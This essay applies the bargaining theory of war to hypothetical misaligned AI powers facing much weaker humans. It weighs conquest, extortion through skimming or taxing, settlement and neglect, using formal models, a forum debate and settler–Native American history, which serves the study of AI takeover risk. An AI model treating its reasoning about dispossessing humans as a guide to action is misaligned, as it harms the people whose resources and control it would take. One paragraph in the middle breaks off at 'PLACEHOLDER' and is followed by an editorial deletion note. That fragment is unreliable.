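# Would balanced AI powers conquer humans or sideline them? The bargaining theory of war applied to AI and weak humans

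## The bargaining model of war

The bargaining model of war is a framework from political science and economics for reasoning about why wars start. It treats war and negotiation as two ways of dividing the same resources. Because war destroys some of those resources, the puzzle is why anyone fights instead of negotiating.

Scholars developed the model to explain wars between states, and writers on AI have begun to use it. Suppose that several AI systems come to control resources and armed force, pursue their own goals, and keep one another in check, and that humans are much weaker than any of them. These AI powers might seize what humans hold, frighten humans into handing it over, make a deal with them, or ignore them. Humans would keep much more in some of these outcomes than in others.

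### Why costly wars are a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why wars keep happening even though they are costly. One explanation is that leaders are irrational. Another is that the people who order a war often enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon thought both mattered in practice but set them aside to ask whether rational leaders who counted the full costs could still end up fighting.

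A proper explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from finding a settlement that would have spared them the fighting. Fearon argued that the common explanation when he wrote, that each side expects to gain more from war than it will lose, leaves this out. Suppose a war would end with one state holding two thirds of a disputed province. Both states could have drawn the border there beforehand and kept their soldiers alive. This holds however small the losses from fighting are and however large the prize is, so wanting what a war might bring is not by itself a reason to fight one.

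He made the same objection to two other familiar explanations. Without a world government, nothing stops a state from attacking, but that does not explain why it would prefer attacking to bargaining. Fear of a rising rival raises a similar question, since the rival has good reason to make concessions to avoid an attack while it is still weak.

In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100. Instead of agreeing, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each person between $30 and $70 is better for both than fighting.

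### The bargaining range

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) uses a version of the model with only two quantities, which is easy to apply to an AI side and a human side. Let the disputed resources total 1, p be the AI side's chance of winning a war, and d be the fraction of the resources the war would destroy. The winner takes the remaining 1 − d, and the loser gets nothing.

A war is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI side on average. Humans win with probability 1 − p, so a war is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to them. Neither side should take less in a negotiation than it expects to get by fighting, so these are the two minimum demands. Add them up and p drops out:

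p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − d

The two sides' demands add up to less than the whole. The remainder is d, the amount that a war would have destroyed, which they can share if they avoid war.

To find the possible deals, call the AI side's share x. The AI side needs x to be at least p(1 − d). Humans receive 1 − x, and they need that to be at least (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as saying that x can be at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Multiplied out, that upper limit equals p(1 − d) + d. So both sides can live with any x for which

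p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ p(1 − d) + d

This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war (at each end, one side is indifferent). Its width is d.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI and humans in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, but he mistakenly gives the upper limit on the AI side's share as (1 − p)(1 − d). That expression is the smallest share that humans will accept.

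Suppose the AI side has a 95% chance of winning (p = 0.95) and war would destroy a tenth of everything (d = 0.10). The AI side's minimum is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which leaves at most 14.5% for humans. The human minimum is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. Humans therefore end up with between 4.5% and 14.5%. This range is ten points wide because war would destroy a tenth of everything, and where it lies depends on the odds of victory.

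Where the deal falls in this range depends on how the two sides bargain. In Powell's example, one side makes a single offer, which the other can accept or refuse. The side making the offer gives the other exactly what it could expect from fighting and keeps the rest, including all that is saved by not fighting. Humans get 4.5% if the AI side makes the offer and 14.5% if they make it themselves. If the two sides exchange several offers, humans seem likely to get a share between these figures.

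Current holdings matter much less than one might expect. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), cover the case where the existing division lies outside the range. One side is then dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than keep that division. Both sides can't be dissatisfied at once, because their minimum demands add up to less than the whole. So the satisfied side gives ground until the other no longer wants to fight, and the border moves without a war.

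Humans start out holding nearly everything. If the numbers above were right, a peaceful bargain would move at least 85.5% of it to the AI side, and every step would be rational for both sides. Whether humans would be worse off than before advanced AI (the pre-AI baseline) depends on how much the total grows. To break even, they would need it to grow about sevenfold if they kept a 14.5% share, and about twenty-two-fold if they kept 4.5%.

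The 4.5% floor also depends on how the model counts the costs of war. In Powell's version, war shrinks the prize, so a side with any chance of winning always expects to get something from fighting. In Fearon's original version, each side's cost is separate and is subtracted from its chance of winning, so it can exceed what that side expects to win. Suppose humans have a 5% chance of winning and value their losses in a war at 20% of the total. War is then worth minus 15% to them, so they would rather hand over everything than fight. They still have a ceiling, because it comes from the costs that the AI side wants to avoid, but they no longer have a floor. Fearon's version seems more realistic for a side as weak as humans would be, since people can lose their lives as well as the resources in dispute.

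### How bargaining fails

Wars do happen, so something must at times keep the sides out of the range. Fearon names three possibilities.

An information problem arises when each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 95%, while humans put it at 80%. With d at 0.10, the AI side wants at least 85.5% and humans want at least 18%, which adds up to more than 100%. The two sides could resolve their disagreement by sharing what they know, but neither has reason to believe the other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could not correct the Russians, because merely claiming to have a good army would have proved nothing, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled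 the plan.

In a commitment problem, the sides may agree about everything, including the odds, and still fail to settle because one of them will later have reason to break its promise and nobody can enforce it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that neither government wanted. Powell thinks that formal work on war has focused too much on information and neglected commitment problems, especially those in which power is shifting. He points to Britain, which became more willing to fight Hitler in 1939 as it grew more certain of what he wanted. If uncertainty had been the only problem, learning more should have made a deal easier.

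Fearon's last possible explanation for war is an indivisible good, one that the sides cannot split, such as a throne. He doubted that this explains many wars, because the sides can usually use money or other concessions to compensate whoever doesn't get the good. Powell argues that two sides could always draw lots for the prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the destruction. If they don't, they cannot trust the loser to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

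None of this predicts a war in any given case. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon's argument, *War Is in the Error Term* being its title, PLACEHOLDER

[Correction: the paragraph just above, beginning "None of this predicts", is an unfinished draft and should be deleted. The section continues from here.]

None of this predicts whether a particular crisis will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon's argument, holds that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had already conceded much of this. Secrets and unenforceable promises are always present in world politics, and he claimed only to have found the ways that rational sides can end up at war.

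### What the model assumes

The model treats each side as a single decision-maker. That is a large simplification for states and a larger one for humanity, which has no single negotiator.

The model also assumes that each side is rational, meaning that it weighs the average result of fighting against the deal on offer and does not enjoy fighting for its own sake. *The puzzle of war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this assumption can fail because leaders may be mistaken or follow domestic incentives that hurt their country, or because some people want things that only a war can give them, such as revenge or glory. Fearon also had doubts, because rational leaders who met an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should conclude that they were less likely to win than they had thought, and he knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned that way.

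The formulas above also assume that both sides are risk-neutral, so that a certain half is worth the same to them as an even chance of everything. Risk aversion widens the bargaining range, because a risk-averse side will accept somewhat less than it would expect to win by fighting in order to avoid the gamble. A risk-seeking side might reject every fixed division, though by Powell's argument it would still do better to draw lots than to fight.

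Baliga and Sjöström's (2024) survey of the formal literature, *Causes of War*, lists further simplifications, including the assumptions that a war ends the contest for good and that weapons cost nothing to maintain. Slantchev drops the second assumption. If a side must pay for a strong defence every year, one war that removes the threat may be cheaper, and the bargaining range can disappear.

### Several AI powers and weak humans

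An AI power is an AI system, or a group of them, that controls resources and force and pursues its own goals. A balance of power holds when no AI power can defeat the others without unacceptable losses. Humans are outside this balance because any one AI power could probably defeat them.

The model may not apply to very weak humans. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models don't apply to much stronger ones, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. In Slantchev's notes, however, even a side that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power as long as it can make victory costly. Setting p to 1 in the formulas above leaves humans with a share between zero and d. The two positions are compatible, since the model can still apply to very weak humans while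 leaving them at most d, which Goldstein expects to be tiny.

A second difficulty is the disagreement point, or what each side gets if they reach no agreement. In Fearon's model this is always war, but an AI power that fails to agree with humans can also do nothing about them. The analysis therefore has to distinguish four outcomes.

Conquest means an AI power takes by force what humans hold, whether or not the humans survive. Frederick the Great attempted conquest in this sense when he invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740, although he did not plan to exterminate anyone.

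Submission means that humans give up control or resources under threat, without a fight. Baliga and Sjöström mention that Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. Carthage got nothing else in return.

In a settlement, both sides accept a division of resources instead of fighting, and the weaker side gets something more than not being attacked. The United States paid Russia for Alaska, for example. The line between settlement and submission is blurry in practice. The United States also paid France for Louisiana, but Fearon notes that military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell. In the model, submission roughly means that the AI power keeps everything saved by avoiding war, while a settlement gives humans part of it.

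Under neglect, AI powers neither attack humans nor bargain with them, because neither is worth the effort. People treat most ant-hills this way. Fearon's model has some room for neglect because he measures the costs of war against what there is to win. When the prize is small, even a war with low costs may not be worth fighting. Humans might then keep most of what they have, or lose a good deal of it by accident, as ants do when somebody builds on their field. They could not successfully demand more, since an AI power content to ignore them loses nothing by refusing.

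## The argument that AI powers would sooner settle than conquer

An AI power that wants resources has a reason to avoid war even if it cares nothing for humans, because war destroys some of what it wants. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and economics, uses this to argue that AI systems with their own goals would mostly compromise with humans. He made the argument in April 2024 in the comments on Leong's Effective Altruism Forum post, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024).

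The post shared a paper of the same name by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, for example by causing its extinction. Dung expects that AI capable of this will become possible, that competition will lead people to build it, and that some of it will be misaligned, with goals its designers did not intend. He then argues that misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity, because power over humans is useful for many different goals. Barnett disagrees with much of the paper, but his argument about war concerns this last step.

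### Barnett's argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. War is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade or compromise, provided that both sides are rational, know enough about each other and can negotiate.
2. This holds whatever the two sides value.
3. It also holds when one side is much more powerful than the other.
4. Therefore, misaligned AI systems would mostly compromise with humans instead of fighting them.

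Barnett bases the claim about the costs of war on Fearon and on what he takes to be a common view among social scientists. He defends the claim about values by pointing out that simple economic models already treat people as completely misaligned with strangers, with each person pursuing his own ends and giving no weight to anyone else's. Economists apply the same models to firms and countries, and rarely find that the models predict war as the norm.

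Barnett says the models are just as robust to differences in power, but he gives less support for this. He asks people to imagine genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, who become far more capable than everyone else. Most expect these beings to trade and compromise with ordinary humans. When he asks why AI would be different, they tend to answer that the engineered humans and emulated minds would share human values. Barnett replies that in the models, the cost of war restrains the strong, not shared values. He is right about the models, but the people he asked based their predictions of peace on shared values, so those predictions are not much evidence that peace would survive without such values.

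He also notes that one could pick out a group of people who together own more than 99% of the world's wealth and could take over the world if they acted as one. He thinks the main reason they don't is poor coordination, and that AI systems might be poorly coordinated too. This seems to support a different conclusion from his. If poor coordination holds such a group back, a group that could coordinate might find war worth the losses.

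His most useful point for a world of several AI powers is that the strength needed to take over the world rises as technology improves. Inventing a gun does not make someone very powerful if other people can have guns too. Similarly, an AI system could be far more capable than any human and still face many others like it, some of which would lose from a takeover. This is a good reason to expect a balance of power, but AI powers that can stop each other from taking over the world might not bother to stop each other from robbing humans.

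The compromise Barnett has in mind need not be generous. He thinks the more or less default result is that humans have a high standard of living but receive, say, less than 1% of world income, and he considers that acceptable.

### Replies from Dung and Wei Dai

Dung replied that by disempowerment he had mainly meant extinction or perpetual oppression. He granted that anyone who expects AI systems to compromise with humans should find Barnett's comfortable version of disempowerment much more likely than his own. But he thought that a human agent who was unified, strong enough to win and wholly indifferent to everyone else's freedom and welfare would plausibly try to take control of humanity. Without the unity or the total indifference, he found the outcome hard to predict.

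Dung's reply does not settle how several AI powers that hold one another in check would behave as a group, because together they are not a unified agent. The reply is a stronger objection to the idea that a single AI power would compromise, since one power could be unified, indifferent and much stronger than humans.

In a comment on Leong's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai wrote that it was sensible to know the theory of war but that he saw no strong argument for deferring to it. After looking into the literature, he had the impression that economists are still pretty confused about war, and he knew of no consensus on which of the more complicated models best explains why people fight. He suggested that because many departures from the simplest model lead to war, war might even be the default, in some sense, among agents that choose their actions purely for their results.

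That last step is too quick, because a long list of things that can go wrong does not show that they usually do. But Barnett's argument needs more than a deal that both sides prefer to war. Goldstein starts from the same model as Barnett but concludes that it gives no strong reason to expect peace between AI and humanity, because he thinks information and commitment problems are especially likely between them.

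Barnett accepted that irrational humans might cause a war with AI systems. He considered this plausible, with a probability above perhaps 10%, but not the default. He pointed out that humans are already irrational, yet the great majority of them are not living in a war zone at any given time. He did not see why replacing one irrational side with a rational one should make war more likely. Wei Dai answered that humans can judge their chances against each other from long experience, but would have no experience of fighting AI.

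The two also disagreed about empathy. Wei Dai thought shared values must contribute to the relative peace among humans today. Barnett objected that people presumably had empathy in 1500, when war was more common. He suggested other causes, such as greater wealth, long-distance trade, older populations and votes for women, without much confidence in any of them. The comparison with 1500 shows that empathy alone cannot explain the decline in war, but empathy may still make war less common. Wei Dai replied that without it there would probably have been more wars both then and now. If he is right, human history makes AI powers look more peaceful than they would be.

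Barnett did not answer what seem to be the two most serious objections. One, raised by Wei Dai, is that humans who made peace with an AI faction that was still growing stronger would have no credible assurance that it would not dispossess them later. AI systems might devise some mechanism to bind themselves, but humans would have to work out whether it was a trick, and it would have to use fewer resources than the two sides had saved by avoiding war. Without such a mechanism, Dai expected humans to lose their property before long, either all at once or gradually through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft.

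The other objection is that humans would produce little compared with what they consume, so society would have no strong incentive to protect them. Wei Dai noted that classes in this position have often lost their property or their lives, giving the example of landlords after communist takeovers. The parallel is imperfect, because communist governments also had ideological reasons to attack landlords. But the economic comparison still applies, because a government could seize the land without losing much work, and an AI power might be able to do the same to humans.

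### When one side is much stronger

Barnett's claim about unequal power is true in a limited sense, because the width of Powell's bargaining range depends on how much a war would destroy, not on the odds of victory. But how much a war would destroy depends on how evenly matched the sides are. Near equals can ruin each other, while a much stronger side may win quickly and lose almost nothing. Goldstein therefore considers only a wide middle band of AI systems, which could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism but would still face hard strategic questions about how to deal with humanity. Barnett doesn't limit the claim this way, and many of the AI systems people worry about would fall outside Goldstein's band.

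Bargaining has costs too, which the simple model leaves out. If a war would destroy 1% of the resources, the two sides together can save at most 1% by settling. Suppose that negotiating with humans and policing the agreement would cost the AI power 2%. It would then do better to fight. If the war would destroy 10%, the same 2% would still leave plenty to gain from a deal. Advanced AI might make negotiation cheaper as well, but there is no reason why both costs should fall at the same rate. So the claim that war costs more than trade becomes less secure as the gap in power grows, and Barnett cannot simply assume that it holds at every level of inequality. (An AI power that finds bargaining too expensive might also leave humans alone, if what they hold is not worth taking.)

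### Thompson's model

An overwhelmingly strong AI power might still hold back because it wants what humans will produce in the future. Thompson (2025) models this idea in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. His AI is superintelligent, gives no weight to human welfare, and wants zinc that humans own so it can make paperclips. Thompson works through four situations, each with humans in a weaker position than the last.

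He begins with governments that can still punish the AI. The AI can buy zinc or steal it, and if it steals, humans decide whether to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by capping its computing power or cutting its access to the internet. The AI does best if it steals and escapes punishment, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. Humans will punish a theft only if doing so would hurt them less than tolerating it. The AI foresees their choice, so it trades if they would punish it and steals if they wouldn't. In the second case, humans tolerate the theft much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

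Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but surrounds it with equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. This case is the closest to a balance of power. Humans cannot resist the local AI, but they can move part of their zinc production to an area where another AI takes less. The local AI can therefore either steal all the zinc at once or skim, taking little enough that humans prefer to stay.

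Let S be what the AI gets in the period when it steals everything, T what it gets in each period if it skims, and s what it gets in each later period once humans have fled. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T larger than s. The AI's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of zinc in the next period. Skimming for ever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

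and stealing is worth

S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging, the AI does at least as well by skimming if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose that stealing yields 10 units, skimming yields 6 per period, and each period after a flight yields 2. By stealing, the AI gains 4 units now and loses 4 in every later period. The condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI will skim if δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, it would get 60 units from skimming and 28 from stealing. At a δ of 0.3, it would get about 8.6 from skimming and 10.9 from stealing, so it would steal.

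How patient the AI must be depends on how much humans can take with them, and miners are easier to move than mines. If the AI were left with 5 units a period after they fled, instead of 2, δ would have to be at least 0.8. Humans also need somewhere better to go, and Thompson assumes that a rival would take less from them, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Even when these conditions hold, the AI never pays for the zinc, because skimming brings in more than trade. Humans avoid ruin but get nothing in return for the zinc, so they have submitted rather than settled.

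In the third situation, humans have no exit, perhaps because the AIs are colluding or one is far stronger than the others. The AI can tax humans heavily while leaving them enough reason to keep producing. Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied how a secure autocrat comes to have an interest in his subjects' output. The condition is the same as before, except that s is now what the AI can take from people who have lost everything and see little point in working. The AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule so that humans would invest more. Thompson acknowledges that slavery fits the same logic. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education to its slaves if that increased what it could extract from them over time.

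He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But even a long-lived AI power has reason to take what it can now if it expects a rival to seize its humans or a newer system to replace it, or if it can invest its takings at a high return. If it could double its zinc every period, a unit now would be worth two units in the next period, so δ would be 0.5, the threshold in the example. If its zinc grew faster than that, it would steal, unless human output was growing too.

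Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. Humans move first and decide whether to produce a large surplus or just enough to live on. The AI would steal a surplus. If there is none, stealing is hardly worth the effort, so the AI either ignores humans or pays them in advance for zinc that they will deliver later. Let E be the value of the zinc to the AI after the payment, I what it gets by ignoring humans, and β its patience over the time until delivery. It pays in advance if

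β ≥ I/E

If I = 3 and E = 5, for example, β must be at least 0.6. Thompson adapts this case from a model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

The argument rests on some strong assumptions. It assumes that the AI can take goods but cannot force anyone to make them. It also assumes that the AI does not take back its payment when it collects the zinc, although it is strong enough to do so and has no future dealings to protect. If it did, humans would expect to lose everything they produced, and the arrangement would break down.

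Thompson also writes that human welfare gets worse from one situation to the next, but by his own payoffs an AI that pays in advance gives humans as much as ordinary trade would, and more than a monopolist that taxes them. This happens because humans under the monopolist have no moves in the model, so they cannot threaten to stop working.

### AI powers that need nothing humans make

Government sanctions can work whether or not an AI needs human products. In all the other situations, the AI spares humans for what they will produce later, and it loses that reason if it can do without their work.

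Suppose that the AI has machines that mine zinc better than humans do. After seizing the mines, it now gets 7 units in each later period instead of 2, while skimming still yields 6. Stealing now yields more both immediately and in every later period, so no amount of patience will make the AI hold back. (In the formula, δ would have to be at least 4/3, which is impossible.) The people's threat to flee no longer deters the AI, since it can run the mines without them. Nor will it pay in advance for zinc that it can get more cheaply by itself.

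Thompson concludes that full predation occurs only when humans cannot impose sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This follows from his assumption that an AI gains more over time from humans it leaves productive. Without that assumption, even a very patient AI would steal.

Thompson gives a reason to keep the assumption. An AI that is better than humans at everything could still gain by leaving the mining to them, because its computing power might be more valuable on harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. This principle of comparative advantage shows that trading with humans can be better than leaving them idle, but not that it is better than replacing them. Humans use land, energy and materials while they work, and an AI power might be able to produce more by running machines on the same resources.

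He also discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans and is indifferent to their resources. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them but might still do them great harm through something like pollution. Humans could then try to bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer if they had nothing it wanted.

Thompson shows how humans who still produce something useful might survive under a much stronger AI power, though in most of his outcomes they pay tribute. His argument is much less reassuring for humans who live off property and produce little, so Wei Dai's worry about pure consumers remains.

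### Settlers and Native Americans

The settlement of the United States offers a partial test of these arguments, because settlers sometimes bought land from Native Americans and sometimes took it by force. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) argue that violence becomes more likely when the costs of fighting fall, for example because one side has better weapons, and that a deal becomes more likely when the costs of negotiating fall. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, restate the condition for trade as the costs of fighting exceeding the sum of the gains from fighting and the costs of negotiating, so high costs of fighting may not lead to a deal if the costs of negotiating are also high.

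Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties with Native Americans to the number of battles. According to the journalist John Tierney's summary in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles soared while treaties ended. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* places the end of the peaceful period earlier, at about 1830. In 1871 Congress voted to ratify no more treaties. By the twentieth century, Americans had paid some $800 million for Native American land, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay on federal policy.

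The early decades fit Barnett's argument well. Settlers negotiated with people whose values were very different from their own, because fighting them was expensive. But his claim that unequal power makes no difference doesn't fit what happened later. As the United States grew stronger, it turned from buying land to seizing it.

Military strength was growing, but land rights also differed between the East and the Plains. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that tribes in the East were mostly farmers with clear land rights that other tribes respected. Tribes on the Plains followed the bison, so it was harder for them to enforce a claim to any particular piece of land and more costly for settlers to buy it.

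Anderson and McChesney also gave an important role to the standing army. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. With a professional army, they could lobby Washington to take it for them and leave taxpayers with much of the bill. The standing army also created, in their words, "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare", even when the population as a whole lost by it. In 1866 General Sherman complained that he could not see how to make a decent excuse for an Indian war, but the years after the Civil War saw more battles with Native Americans than any other period.

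The timing makes it hard to say how much the standing army explains the shift from treaties to battles. Tierney dates the army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative and Independent Institute date it to the end of the Civil War. If the later date is right, the army can't explain why battles had begun to outnumber treaties more than twenty years earlier, though it could still explain why the fighting then became so much worse. Decade totals can't separate the army's effect from that of westward expansion, because the army grew as the frontier moved west.

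Candela and Geloso compare two French colonies in what is now Canada. The Acadians, who settled around the Bay of Fundy, lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century, until the British deported most of the Acadians in 1755. The colonists could have gained by taking more of the land, which was good for farming, but no government was willing to fight for them, so they would have had to fight and pay for any war themselves. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent a regiment of 1,200 men in 1665 to a colony of about 3,200 people, and taxpayers in France paid for most of its campaign against the Mohawks.

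Who paid for a war seems to have mattered less than whether the same people decided to start it. Before 1867, Britain both paid for troops on the Canadian frontier and set policy there. Candela and Geloso report that conflicts there were fewer and less intense than in the United States. Acadia is only one case, though, and the Acadians had no army of their own. Their peace with the Mi'kmaq is little evidence of how they would have behaved if strong enough to win easily.

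Counting treaties as peaceful trade also hides much coercion. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, add it to the model. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Indigenous people choose how strongly to resist. The settlers then make an offer for the land, and a refusal leads to all-out war. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find that the settlers use violence before making an offer so that they can pay less. Violence here includes threats, as well as settlement that drove away game and spread disease. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also find that settlers were less likely to seize land outright from people who had come to depend on the settlers' economy, since such people valued the payment more. Humans who relied on AI powers for food, medicine or work might accept a small payment for the same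 reason.

In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested a theory of this kind on treaties between Native Americans and the US government, and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for land. Many of the treaties therefore look more like submission than negotiated settlement.

Even selling land did not always bring security. In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres to the government for $1,410,000, about six cents an acre. According to the Independent Institute, the government failed to pay. By 1862 thousands of settlers had moved onto the land, the crops failed, and the Sioux tried to take the land back by force. The army defeated them within about a month. Wei Dai fears something similar for humans, who might accept a peace and then find that nobody would make the stronger side keep to it.

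The building of the transcontinental railway also provides some evidence on whether the strong will spare people for their labour. After the Civil War, its chief engineer, Grenville Dodge, proposed that the army force Plains Indians to prepare the ground for the tracks. The government rejected the plan and went on fighting them. Thompson's patient slave-owner would have wanted their work, but the railway companies could find other workers and needed the Plains Indians' land.

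AI powers would probably need standing forces to keep one another in check. Using those forces against humans might then take few extra resources, unless it left a power exposed to its rivals. The comparison with the settlers is too pessimistic in one respect, because an AI power that commanded its own forces would have to bear the burden of a war itself. But an AI power can also be a group of many systems, and some of them might gain from a war while the others bore the burden.

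## How large a share weak humans could win, and how it shrinks

AI powers that preferred a deal to a war could still leave humans with very little. In Powell's model of war, the largest share humans could get shrinks as they become weaker. Humans may do better if they supply something that AI powers need, but only while the need lasts.

### The ceiling

With p as the AI side's chance of winning and d as the fraction of the resources that a war would destroy, the AI side won't accept less than p(1 − d), so the most that humans can win is

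1 − p(1 − d)

At this share the AI side is indifferent between the deal and a war.

If the AI side has a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy 2% of the resources, fighting is worth 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97% of the resources, to the AI side, so humans can get at most about 3%. If the AI side's chance of winning is 99.9% and a war would destroy only 0.1%, humans can get at most about 0.2%.

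The ceiling also equals (1 − p) + pd. The first term is the human chance of winning, and the second is what the AI side expects to lose in a war it wins. Humans with almost no chance of winning therefore depend for their share on the damage they could do while losing. In the first example, that damage accounts for two of the three percentage points. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 99.9% but a war would still destroy 2%, humans could still get about 2.1%.

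### The Nash bargaining solution

Humans would reach the ceiling only if they could make the AI side a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. When neither side has that advantage, economists often predict the result with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side's gain is what it would get from a deal minus what it would get without one, which is called its disagreement point. The solution is the deal that makes the product of the two gains largest.

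In the first example, if disagreement means war, humans can expect about 1% and the AI side about 97%. That leaves two percentage points for a deal to divide. The solution is to split them evenly, because that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The product is 1 if each side takes one point, but 0.75 if the AI side takes 1.5 points and humans take 0.5. Humans therefore end up with about 2%.

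Nash showed that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the sides waste none of the available gains and that sides in identical positions get equal shares. A later version drops the equal-shares condition and gives more weight to the side with more bargaining power, which a side might have because it is more patient or better at committing to a position. If the AI side had nine tenths of the bargaining power, it would take nine tenths of the two points, and humans would end up with about 1.2%.

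The table adds this reference's opening example, a 95% chance of winning. The last column shows how much total resources would have to grow for humans to be as well off as before if they won the largest possible share.

| AI side's chance of winning | Fraction a war would destroy | Human minimum | Even split of the gains | Human ceiling | Growth needed at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 7 times |
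| 99% | 2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 34 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.20% | 500 times |

An even split divides only the gains from avoiding a war, not what humans owned before the AI side appeared. Nash noted in 1953 that the disagreement point depends on what each side can do to the other. If the AI side gets better at fighting, the human disagreement point worsens, so humans get less even under a rule that treats both sides alike.

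### When exchange keeps humans at their baseline

Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses the Nash solution to compare a peaceful bargain with the world before AI. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. Mohseni argues that as AI becomes more capable, the mutual need and benefit that many people hope for between humans and AI will last only if the AI also cares about humans.

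In most of his results, all AI systems together bargain as one party and all humans as another. They divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans have the whole unit. AI then makes resources m times as productive in human hands, so humans can live as well as before on less. If h is their share, their payoff is

1 − e^(−mh)

Humans' payoff rises with h, their share of resources, but each additional bit adds less. Before AI, h and the productivity of resources, m, are both 1. The payoff is the same whenever mh = 1, so humans need a share of 1/m to stay at their pre-AI baseline. That is a third of resources if AI makes them three times as productive, and a tenth if it makes them ten times as productive.

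The AI's output depends on how many resources it has and on whether humans cooperate. Mohseni uses θ for the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity it keeps without human help. θ ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without humans, to 1, where it doesn't need them. To get human help, the AI must leave humans at least enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure.

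Suppose that the AI cares nothing for humans. If it takes all the resources and does without human help, it produces θ of its maximum output. If it leaves humans a share h and they cooperate, it produces 1 − h. It is better off cooperating only if h is less than 1 − θ, while humans are better off than before AI only if h is more than 1/m. A share that satisfies both exists only if

1/m < 1 − θ

The share that sustains human labour must also be smaller than 1 − θ. If m is 10 and the AI could produce 60% of its maximum output alone, it would give up to 40% of the resources for human help. Humans need just over 10%, so there is plenty of room for a deal. If the AI could produce 95% alone, it would give up at most 5%, and humans would fall below their baseline.

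The AI's capability, meaning how much it can produce from each unit of resources, does not appear in the condition. An AI that becomes twice as productive doubles what it gets both with and without human help. Capability still matters because more capable AI is likely to need humans less. Mohseni assumes this rather than proving it, and he accepts that AI's dependence on humans might never end if new tasks for them kept appearing.

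Thompson's appeal to comparative advantage does not escape this result, because what humans add still has to be worth more than the resources they need. Competition among AI powers for human partners would help more, because they could bid up the human share. They would stop at 1 − θ, however, since beyond that point even the winner would do better alone. If each could produce 95% of its maximum without humans, no number of bidders would push the human share above 5%. (Human groups that offer the same help can also undercut one another, and then each gets only its disagreement payoff.)

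Some biological partnerships have ended when one side stopped needing the other. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform their essential function. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Unequal partnerships can also last, as between people and domesticated animals, but the stronger partner then controls the weaker one's reproduction. Horses are an imperfect comparison to humans because they had no property and could not threaten their owners.

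### The damage humans could do

Human leverage can also come from the damage humans could do if bargaining failed. Mohseni measures this damage as a fraction γ of the output that the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help. Without a deal, the AI would now get θ − γ, so it is willing to leave humans up to 1 − θ + γ. The condition for keeping humans at their baseline becomes

1/m < 1 − θ + γ

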